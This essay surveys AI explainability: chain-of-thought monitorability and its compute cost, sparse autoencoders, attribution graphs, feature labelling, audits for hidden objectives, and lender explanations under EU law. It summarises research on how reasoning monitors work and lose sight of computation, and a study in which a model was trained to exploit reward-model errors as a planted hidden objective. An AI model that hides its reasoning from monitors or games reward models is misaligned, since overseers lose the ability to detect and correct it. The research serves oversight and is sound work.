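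A developer may be able to choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length and solves the same share of problems. The smaller model's reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, possibly because a large model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of the work can happen inside the network without appearing in the text.

OpenAI's researchers trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of up to about 100. They gave all the models the same further training in maths, science and coding, then compared their monitorability at equal levels of ability. In general, a developer who planned to run a large model at a low reasoning setting could get better monitorability by running a smaller model at a higher setting.

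Switching to a smaller model that reasons for longer takes more computing overall. Suppose a large model needs 10 units of computing per token and writes 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. A smaller model might need only 2 units per token but 8,000 tokens to do equally well, for a total of 16,000. With 16,000 units, the developer could instead let the large model reason for longer and probably get slightly better answers. OpenAI calls both the extra computing and the small loss of ability a *monitorability tax*.

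The smaller model may also take longer to answer, which the comparison did not account for. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well, so the size of the tax is uncertain. They measured ability only in maths, science and coding, the subjects in which the models had received further training.

Longer reasoning is not necessarily more intuitive for people. The monitor in most of these tests was GPT-5 Thinking, a large language model, at a high reasoning setting. It can read 8,000 tokens in seconds, while a person would need about half an hour. The developer also has to pay for the monitor's computing, and monitors in the tests generally did better when they reasoned for longer.

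Asking follow-up questions can avoid some of this extra computation. After a model answered, the researchers asked it a question, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, and gave the monitor the model's reasoning about that question. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. A developer could ask such questions only about suspicious cases instead of having the model reason longer for every answer. However, the models' final replies to these questions helped the monitor less than the reasoning behind them, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

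OpenAI has since released code and data for part of its test suite and added monitorability results to its reports on several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Regular measurements matter because monitorability can change with training. OpenAI found no substantial decline over two large training runs that rewarded successful answers, but two runs are not enough to rule out a decline at larger scales.

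Training can also improve monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to keep information about its eventual output in its reasoning, without specifying in advance which kinds of misconduct a monitor will look for. The method restored much of the monitorability that models had lost through other training. It also helped monitors predict the safety-related behaviour of ordinary models on three benchmarks. If this works for larger models, developers may be able to get more informative reasoning without switching to a smaller model.

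## Explaining the internals of large language models

Most of the language models that alignment researchers want to understand are dense, and training a weight-sparse replacement for one would take far too much computing, so researchers have to study the networks that developers have already built. At each token, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, one for each unit. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers think this happens because of *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept across many units. If they are right, examining units one by one won't reveal much, and researchers first need to find better pieces to examine.

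### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of active features, which it picks from a much larger dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The first line turns the activations x into a score for every feature in the dictionary and sets negative scores to zero. The second line rebuilds the activations. Each feature has a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as x, and the autoencoder multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds up the results. Training then minimises

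‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction x̂. The second is the sum of the scores, multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives a shorter list and a worse reconstruction.

Suppose a layer has only two units and the dictionary has three features: "money" with direction (1, 0), "question" with direction (0, 1), and "question about a loan" with direction (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3.2, 4), the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly with a loan-question score of 5 and a money score of 0.2, which gives a total of 5.2 when λ is 1. But it can lower the total to about 4.9 by dropping "money" and giving "question about a loan" a score of 4.62. This shortens the list to one feature, but the reconstruction is no longer exact, at (2.77, 3.70).

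Most of that error comes from the penalty shrinking the score that remains, as it did with the feature attributions in the earlier case. Newer designs avoid this by penalising the number of active features instead of the size of their scores. One of them, JumpReLU, sets scores below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, the loan-question score could then be 5.12, and the squared error would fall from 0.28 to 0.03, though the small money signal would still be missing.

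In practice, autoencoders also leave a remainder that no feature describes. If the network uses this remainder, an explanation built from the features is incomplete, however clear each feature is.

### How much the remainder matters

To find out whether the remainder matters, researchers put the reconstruction back into the network in place of the original activations and measure how much worse the network predicts text. Karvonen and colleagues use a score called loss recovered:

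(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the intact model's prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. A score of 1 means no damage. The score can make serious damage look small because replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros increases the loss so much. Suppose the three losses are 2, 2.5 and 12. The score is then 0.95, but the 0.5 increase in loss means the model typically gives the right next token about 39% less probability than before.

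Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two small language models, with an average of 20 to 1,000 active features per token. Using more active features improved reconstruction but often made interpretation harder. They suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise, although no number was best on every test. The designs differed clearly in fidelity for explanations with fewer than 100 active features, but most performed about equally well between 100 and 500.

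The choice of fidelity measure also affects how steep the trade-off looks. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders with 80 and 160 active features on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Doubling the number of active features hardly changed the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captured, but it generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. Evidently, a small part of the variance can matter a great deal to later layers. In the smallest model, the damage was small when the researchers inserted the reconstruction in the first two layers, much larger in the next few, and then gradually smaller again.

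Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn such measurements into a guarantee. They build a substitute for the language model that uses only reconstructed activations, and only features that appeared in an earlier sample of text. They then prove that

original model's average loss ≤ substitute's average loss + average gap + Δη

The gap is the difference in loss with and without the reconstruction. η is the share of new texts that need a feature from outside the sample, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that one text could cause. If the substitute's loss is 5 bits per token, the gap is 1 bit, Δ is 20 bits and η is 2%, the original model's loss is at most 5 + 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 6.4 bits per token, plus an allowance for sampling error.

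Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a guarantee as informative if it beats guessing uniformly among all tokens. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of 17 bits, so a guarantee of 16 bits would pass. All three models they tested passed, and in Llama-3-8B the later layers were much easier to certify than the early and middle ones. But the guarantee concerns an average, so an autoencoder could pass while missing the one feature that makes a model misbehave on rare inputs. They also do not address whether the features mean anything to people.

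Autoencoders for large models are themselves large, and shrinking them loses some fidelity. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reduces the number of learned values in the decoder, the part that stores the features' directions. On a language model with 70 million parameters, its decoders used between 2.6 and 73 times fewer of these values than a standard decoder. The larger versions came close to the standard autoencoder's fidelity, and fidelity declined smoothly as they got smaller. This saves storage, which is only one of the resources needed to train and use an autoencoder.

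### Short lists with misleading entries

The features in a short list can also mislead. Suppose a network represents both "pig" and "mammal". Every text about a pig should activate both features, but the autoencoder can shorten the list by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. A researcher who sees the second feature activate on texts about cows, dogs and whales will probably label it "mammal". When it doesn't activate on a text about pigs, she may conclude that the network doesn't treat pigs as mammals. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

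Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions and features that were easier to describe, but they also made absorption worse in every design tested. The effect was only slight in the Matryoshka design, which learns general and specific features together. This design separated concepts better than the others, but its reconstructions were somewhat worse. A researcher who chose an autoencoder only by its sparsity and fidelity would therefore have rejected the one that best separated the concepts.

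Those two measures are not enough, as an extreme case shows. With an unlimited dictionary, an autoencoder could give every possible set of activations its own feature. Each list would have one entry and each reconstruction would be perfect, but the entry would only name the text that produced the activations. The explanation is short because the reader has to look everything up elsewhere, as with "profile P" in the lending example.

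### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the network gets from one representation to the next. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which trace those steps for a single prompt. The researchers, at Anthropic, built each graph as follows:

- They built a replacement model, with a cross-layer transcoder in place of the layers that process each token separately.
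- For a given prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. They also added *error nodes*, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's.
- They calculated how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
- They deleted the nodes and connections with little influence, then grouped and labelled the remaining features by hand.

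With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of the contributions to it. If a "Texas" feature gets 4 from "Dallas" features, 1 from a "state" feature and 1 from an error node, its total input is 6 and the graph explains five-sixths of it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also included a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then tested this explanation in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for saying a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the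 model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the replacement would not be expected to produce California's capital if the model had only memorised the original answer.

### How faithful the graphs are

In Ameisen and colleagues' study of a small, 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases. Agreement in the agent-memory study was 98.7%, but the tests were different. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, which are the easiest to match.

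Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but only because these nodes supply whatever is missing. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and misspellings, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not explain how the model had recognised the request, even though safety researchers would want to understand such requests.

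To test the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues disabled features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The predicted and actual influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfectly matching order. In a broader test, they made the same change in both models. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly after that. A larger transcoder reproduced the activations better, but it was slightly less faithful to the direction of the effects and considerably less faithful to their size.

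The method cannot answer some questions. When Claude chose "1945" from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it picked option B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified the correct option. That step depended on the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining.

The cross-layer design gives up some faithfulness to make graphs easier to read. For one prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into one. The longer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other, but the shorter graph did not. If the features interact this way in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

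### Cutting a graph down to a readable size

A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Finding the smallest circuit that explains an output is computationally hard, so the researchers instead rank the nodes by influence and delete those at the bottom. Ameisen and colleagues report the results of four cut-off points for one prompt about an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
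|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or deleted nodes. It describes the replacement model, so a high score does not guarantee that the explanation covers everything that determines the original model's output. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers the score by 0.17. Removing only 28 more lowers it by another 0.12, because the remaining nodes are more important.

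Most readers see an even simpler version, a diagram with perhaps a dozen labelled boxes. This version is the easiest to understand, but nobody has measured its technical accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

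### Computing and human time

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. At $3 an hour, that would be about $630 and $11,500. The larger transcoder takes 18 times as much computing because, besides being for a larger model, it has more features and trains on more text. Anyone with access to a trained transcoder can use it for any number of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that produces attribution graphs for popular open models, so other researchers don't have to write their own.

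The human time spent on analysis is harder to share. Anthropic estimates that understanding one circuit takes a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt takes three hours, successful or not, one useful explanation takes 12 hours on average, and 100 take about 30 working weeks. Even the successful attempts explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

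Larger transcoders take more computing, but they can improve the first part of this process. As Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of features for Haiku, the lists of active features became shorter and the reconstruction error fell. The largest version, with 30 million features, had an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 22%. The larger transcoders also had more specific features, which somebody then had to group. For example, no single feature was active on all 12 prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during".

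### Automatic descriptions of features

Reading 30 million features at one minute each would take a person about 500,000 hours, so researchers use a language model to write the descriptions. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, the model is given passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The model is then given new passages, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The description's score is the share of correct predictions.

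This test is good at exposing vague descriptions but poor at exposing ones that are too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to refunds but is described as "money". If the test compares passages about refunds with passages about gardening, football and the weather, "money" separates them almost perfectly. To expose the mistake, the test would also need passages about salaries and rent.

People make this kind of mistake too, although Ameisen and colleagues found their own labels more reliable than automatic ones, which they sometimes used as a starting point. They at first thought that a feature in Haiku represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Every example they had seen fitted both descriptions. But ten combinations of final digits give a sum ending in 5, and the feature responds to two of them at most. The researchers noticed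 the error because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a similar mistake about a "refusal" feature would be much harder to find.

The cost depends on how many features need a description. If each description takes 5,000 tokens to write and test, describing all 30 million features would cost $30,000 with a small language model at $0.20 per million tokens, and $450,000 with a more capable one at $3 per million. A researcher who wants to explain a single prompt of 50 tokens needs descriptions only for the features active on it. At 235 active features per token, that is at most 11,750 features, or about $176 with the more expensive model. A researcher searching for unknown faults can't limit the descriptions in this way, because they don't know which prompts trigger the faults.

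### From activations to sentences

Some newer methods turn activations directly into text without using a dictionary. The simplest, the logit lens, shows which next words an intermediate layer would predict if it were the last. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also covers Patchscopes, which uses the language model itself to explain its intermediate states, and LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to describe activations in words. With such a tool, an auditor could ask in plain English whether the model represents the user as a child.

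A sentence is easier to read than a list of 235 features, and producing one takes little computation after training, but its faithfulness is much harder to judge. When an attribution graph fails, as it did with the malware request, it is full of error nodes, so the researcher can see that she has no explanation. A language model asked to describe the same activations would still write a fluent sentence. It might correctly say that the user wants a program to steal passwords, but a reader could have guessed that from the prompt. The description would seem successful even if the tool had extracted nothing about how the original model recognised the request.

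Natural language autoencoders provide a partial check by having a second model try to rebuild the activations from the sentence alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the original, the sentence must contain information about them, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information. For example, a lender's neural network could encode an applicant's age in its activations because age is correlated with income, yet never use it to make the decision. The sentence "the applicant is 62" would then describe the activations accurately but be a misleading explanation for refusing the loan. To rule this out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the decision changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California.

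Without a fair test, fluent sentences probably raise plausibility faster than faithfulness. The evidence is indirect. In the earlier experiment with charts, a language model's text raised people's trust and their feeling of understanding. A fair test would compare the sentences with guesses from a language model that had seen only the prompt. If the guesses did as well, the activations would have contributed nothing.

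### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether alignment work needs complete explanations of a network or only tools that help with particular tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls these approaches "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability.

One argument for completeness is that a partial explanation can hide dangerous behaviour. Showing that a model has none requires accounting for everything that could produce it, including whatever is in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe the ideal as a set of understandable parts whose connections hold for every input, and acknowledge that graphs for single prompts fall short of it. Looser standards can also leave contradictions unresolved. *Evaluating Explanations* recounts how two research teams studied networks trained on the same algebra task and published contradictory explanations that both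 seemed valid. It favours stricter tests, such as compact proofs, partly because they give a reason to prefer one explanation over another.

Such proofs have so far given useful guarantees only for very small networks, but developers are releasing large ones now. Researchers on the pragmatic side therefore judge a tool by whether it helps with a task that has a known answer. He and colleagues used their autoencoders to find features linked to refusal, starting from a single example of a refused request. Strengthening selected features made the Qwen3 models more likely to refuse. This gave the researchers some control over refusals without fully explaining how they arise, although their test counted any response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

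Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods outperformed them on several benchmark tasks. If a researcher only wants to detect one known concept, a small classifier trained on labelled examples may need less computation and be more accurate. An autoencoder is more useful when the researcher doesn't know in advance which concepts to look for.

Auditing experiments test for that situation by planting a fault in a model and asking investigators to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the fault was. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training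 data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. Lindsey and colleagues later used a model from the same project as a case study for attribution graphs.

The result supports the pragmatic view, because the successful teams did not need a complete explanation of the network. But it doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, since those teams could also search the training data. The researchers had deliberately trained the fault into the model, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by accident. Three successes among four teams on a single model are also too few to establish a detection rate.

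Even a reliable detection rate would support only a limited conclusion about a model that passed. Suppose 10% of models have a serious hidden fault, and an audit finds 75% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a fault, and the audit misses 25 of them. It passes 925 models, about 2.7% of which are faulty. That is a large improvement on 10% and may justify the audit, but a developer who needed the risk to be below one in a thousand would have to find nearly all of the remaining faults. Combining several imperfect tools could achieve this if they missed different faults. If they all relied on the same autoencoder, they could all miss a fault in the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

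## Explanations for lay users and for auditors

An auditor may want descriptions of thousands of internal features, while a loan applicant wants a few sentences. A developer can write one explanation for both or a separate one for each. Separate explanations can suit their readers better, but they may contradict each other, and a simple version may hide something the detailed version would reveal.

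### Matching explanations to tasks

Tadesse and colleagues let users choose the weight of each property because different tasks seem to need different ones. Two of their three examples come from *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024). As in the earlier alien experiments, participants dealt with imaginary patients. Each had one of three tasks:

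- **Forbidden feature:** decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait to make a diagnosis.
- **What if:** decide whether a patient's risk score had gone up or down after one measurement changed.
- **Prediction:** work out whether the system would class an alien as healthy or sick.

Participants saw one of four kinds of feature attributions to help them. The first was as faithful as possible. The other three were as faithful as possible while also being short, stable, or both.

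Stability can conflict with faithfulness when a model's output zigzags around a trend. Suppose a lender's estimate of default risk generally falls by one percentage point for every extra $1,000 of income, but rises slightly between $30,000 and $31,000. For an applicant who earns $30,500, a faithful local explanation is that more income raises her estimated risk. That is true of an extra $100, but an extra $10,000 would lower the estimate. The general trend would be more useful to her if she is wondering whether to reapply after a promotion.

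The researchers first ran the experiment on simulated users, which were small decision trees trained to do the tasks. They then repeated it with real people in four set-ups where the simulated results had differed, including the prediction task with a time limit. Of the 287 people they recruited online, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left a median of 10 for each combination of set-up and explanation. Everyone practised on 10 cases and then answered 30 test questions.

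The clearest result came from the forbidden-feature task, where people with the most faithful explanations did better than every other group. The forbidden feature often had only a small influence, and a short or stable explanation could miss it.

Tadesse and colleagues overstate the evidence on "what if" questions when they cite it as showing that stable explanations work better than faithful ones. Among all participants, the stable explanations were clearly better only than the short ones. Their advantage over the faithful ones appeared when Nofshin and colleagues looked only at the top-scoring half of each group, about five people in each.

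On the prediction task, faithful explanations beat those that were both short and stable. With a time limit, no kind clearly beat another in the full sample. Overall, real participants confirmed 7 of the 17 differences that the simulation had predicted, and the top-scoring half confirmed 13. None of the differences was in the opposite direction from the prediction.

Nofshin and colleagues made such differences easier to find by choosing systems for which the properties conflict and favouring test questions that simulated users had got right only with the explanation expected to be best. The experiment therefore shows that the best explanation can depend on the task, but not how often it does in practice. For some systems, such as a lender's model that checks only income, the best explanation would be the same for every task because one explanation would be the shortest, most faithful and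 most stable.

In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues propose priorities for choosing explanation methods for each audience. They think a person affected by a decision most needs an intuitive explanation that suggests what she could change. They think an auditor most needs one that she can compare with expert knowledge, even if lay readers could not follow it. They want explanations for every audience to be faithful. They did not test these priorities with users.

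### What finance professionals say they need

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly from European institutions, and asked them to rank five considerations for using AI: accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance with the law, cost and speed. They did not analyse the rankings statistically, because the sample was small and they mainly wanted to hear the participants' reasons for their rankings.

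Participants generally treated model accuracy and compliance as prerequisites for considering a system. Ease of understanding then determined whether people would adopt the system and could defend its decisions, while cost and speed limited what was feasible.

Some people already give different explanations to different audiences. A consultant who certifies AI systems described explanations that become more technical the further back one traces a decision. A customer might hear only "no, because your balance is too low", while developers and auditors need to see the steps that led to that decision.

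Translating between these levels can be difficult. One participant showed SHAP charts to a business team used to regression coefficients, and the team could not follow them. He had to sort the effects by hand into categories such as "linear" and "inverse". Another used language models to put Shapley values into plain words. This is faster, but a third participant warned that a language model's explanation may have little to do with the input and must be constantly checked by hand.

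The time available also depends on the audience. A project manager said he could start a job in the evening during development and collect the results in the morning. A colleague at the same bank said nobody would use a tool that took an hour to answer. A lender may therefore have a whole night to compute material for an auditor, but only seconds to answer a waiting customer.

Evite and colleagues interviewed professionals but no customers. These self-reports reflect what professionals believe customers need, which may differ from what helps customers understand a decision.

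### What European law requires

European law expects explanations of automated decisions to be both easy to understand and true. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the referring Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, while the assessment had found her not creditworthy.

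The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice observed that "meaningful" can refer to how intelligible or how valuable the information is, and treated these meanings as complementary. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" and be concise and intelligible, so the same duty requires both technical accuracy and intuitiveness.

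The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, so a lender could not meet its duty by publishing its network's parameters. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions that it would be more suitable to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

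CK also needed a way to check what the company told her. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule. But the scores would reveal data about other people, and the formula might be a trade secret. The Court decided that a company that raises such objections must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

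The result resembles a two-layer system in which the person gets a concise explanation and an official can examine the details. However, the official may become involved only after a dispute, and disputes can be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information, and the case was still going on more than five years later.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires developers to give the organisations that use their systems instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Instructions for a complex system can be both concise and complete in this sense because they cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and don't have to describe the whole model.

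Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. This right can apply even when a member of staff makes the final decision. Krutský and colleagues note that the article exempts critical infrastructure, and that scholars dispute whether the Act legally requires XAI methods at all.

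The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late, and that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Article 13 is one of these requirements, so a lender's credit model would normally have to comply with it from December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, and its date may not have moved.

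### A letter for the applicant and a file for the auditor

If a lender uses a different method for each audience, two correct explanations can be hard to reconcile. Suppose the four-condition model refuses an applicant whose only strength is a long savings record. She receives a counterfactual letter stating that a guarantor would have been enough. The auditor receives a SHAP chart that compares her with someone who meets none of the conditions. The model would refuse both people, so every feature in the chart has a value of zero, and the auditor could not use it to confirm the letter.

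The lender can avoid this by deriving the letter from the same rule that it gives the auditor. Suppose it uses a neural network with 30 yes/no features, which takes 10 milliseconds to assess an application. Its engineers find that the four-condition rule matches the network's decisions on 9,960 of 10,000 past applications. The lender then prepares:

- **A letter** that tells each refused applicant every way in which she could have qualified under the rule.
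- **An audit file** with the full rule, the 40 applications on which it was wrong, and access to the network.
- **An automatic check** that the letter follows from the rule and that the network itself would have made the decisions the letter describes.

A refused applicant can qualify under the rule in exactly two ways, by adding whatever she lacks from either pair of conditions, and neither way requires more than two changes. Someone with a steady income and a guarantor might read: "We would have approved your application if you had had either low debt or a long savings record, with everything else unchanged."

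The check runs the network on every change of one or two features. With 30 features, there are 30 single changes and 435 pairs, so this takes 465 runs, or just under five seconds. It confirms the routes in the letter and finds any others that the rule missed.

| | What it leaves out | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | The full rule and the treatment of other applicants | Each listed route would have led to approval, with the rest of the application unchanged | Hardly any computing once the rule exists |
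| Audit file | How the network works inside, and how it treats kinds of applicant missing from the records | The rule matched 99.6% of the recorded decisions | Less than two minutes of computing, plus the engineers' time to find the rule and study its errors |
| Check | Changes to three or more features | No unlisted change of one or two features would have led to approval | About five seconds per refusal, or at most 13 hours for 10,000 applications |

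A letter that follows from the rule can still be false, because the rule is sometimes wrong about the network. In the 40 cases where the rule and the network disagree, the lender can't derive a truthful letter from the rule, so a member of staff has to investigate, which would take 20 hours at half an hour per case. The rule may also match the network's decision but be wrong about what would have changed it, and only a test on the network would show that.

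The wording of the letter affects how much computing the check needs. "With everything else unchanged" covers only one altered application, which takes one run to test. "Whatever else is in your application" would require the month-long check of every combination of the other 28 features. The narrower claim is usually enough for an applicant who wants to know what would have helped her.

The check may also reveal changes that an applicant cannot make, as with the woman whose bank would have approved her if she had been a man. A letter limited to practical advice would omit this, but the audit file must include it. There is also a good argument for telling her. The Court held that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their views on a decision and contest it, and evidence of discrimination would help her do that.

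### A true letter that leaves out the easiest route

Suppose the lender saves effort by basing its letters on the two-condition rule, which predicts approval only for people with a steady income and low debt. The applicant whose only qualification is a long savings record then reads: "We refused your application because you do not have a steady income and your debt is too high." She may spend two years finding a permanent job and paying off her debt, although she could have qualified that week by having her sister sign as a guarantor.

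Everything in the letter is true. She would have got the loan with a steady income and low debt, so a check of only that route would find no fault. The check must also search for routes that the letter omits. Trying each single change takes 30 runs of the model, or about a third of a second, and shows that adding a guarantor would also have got her the loan.

Nine of the 16 types of applicant are refused, and the two-condition rule would produce a letter with a valid route for each. But every letter would omit the route through a guarantor and a long savings record. For two of these types, including hers, the omitted route requires fewer changes than the one in the letter.

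The two-condition rule may have a high agreement rate, such as the 99.4% in the earlier example, but that only measures how well it predicts decisions. She already has her decision and wants to change it, so one extra sentence about guarantors would have helped her far more than a higher agreement rate.

### Simple explanations that reassure

The lender in this example was careless, but a company can also choose a simplified explanation because it discourages complaints. This is the main objection to giving lay users a separate explanation. The company decides what to leave out and benefits if the reader feels satisfied, while the reader can't check the explanation against the system.

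In *How do I fool you?* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether misleading explanations can increase trust in a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, along with explanations that closely agreed with its decisions but did not mention either. People who knew about criminal law were more willing to trust the model when they saw these explanations than when they saw ones that revealed its use of race and gender.

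An explanation can match most of a model's decisions but cite the wrong feature, because a harmless-looking feature often accompanies the one that matters. Suppose a lender's network refuses all 500 mothers of young children among its 10,000 applicants and approves everyone else. Of these mothers, 480 work part-time, as do 20 other applicants. The lender explains that it refuses part-time workers. This explanation is wrong about the 20 mothers who work full-time and the 20 other part-time workers, but right about the other 9,960 applicants.

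The misleading explanation therefore agrees with its network 99.6% of the time, as often as the four-condition rule agrees with the other lender's network. An applicant who saw only that figure would have no reason to trust one explanation more than the other.

### Disclosure, requests and audits

Publishing error rates would expose a crude simplification but may not expose a well-chosen one. Separate rates for different groups help somewhat. In the example, the explanation is right for 96% of the mothers and 99.8% of everyone else, a gap that might not alarm a busy auditor. The explanation is wrong for all 20 mothers who work full-time, but this becomes obvious only if somebody thinks to look at them separately.

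The lender could also provide a fuller explanation on request. This takes little extra work if the audit file already exists, and it keeps the standard letter short. But people have to suspect a problem before they ask, and the applicant whose letter mentions only income and debt has no reason to ask about guarantors.

A more useful version would let applicants test their own changes. An applicant could enter "What if I had a guarantor?" and see the network's decision in 10 milliseconds. She could find ways to qualify that the letter omitted without reading the full rule. The lender may object that dishonest applicants would use the tool to find which false statement would get them a loan. It could reduce this risk by verifying their documents, but this would take more staff time.

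An auditor can test the short version more easily than a lay user can because she can change one feature at a time. In the part-time example, she takes a refused mother's application, changes the working hours to full-time, and runs the network again. The network still refuses the application. If she instead removes the information that the mother has young children, the network approves it. These two runs show that the lender's explanation is wrong about this applicant, whatever its agreement rate.

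For this to work, the auditor has to test the letters that applicants received. An accurate audit file is no evidence that the letters are accurate, and a lender that chooses the sample could leave out inaccurate letters. With access to the network, the auditor could repeat the automatic check on all 10,000 applications in 13 hours or less, so she would have little need to take a sample.

The auditor might have trouble getting that access. A private auditor depends on what the lender agrees to provide, while the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work. The Court's ruling on trade secrecy claims helps only if the authority has the staff and skills to test what it receives.

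An auditor cannot tell from running the network whether applicants understand their letters. Someone who reads that she needed "either low debt or a long savings record" may still think she needs both. The auditor could show the letter to people like the applicants and ask which of several changes would be enough for approval. If many answer wrongly, the lender has to rewrite the letter, even though every statement in it is true.
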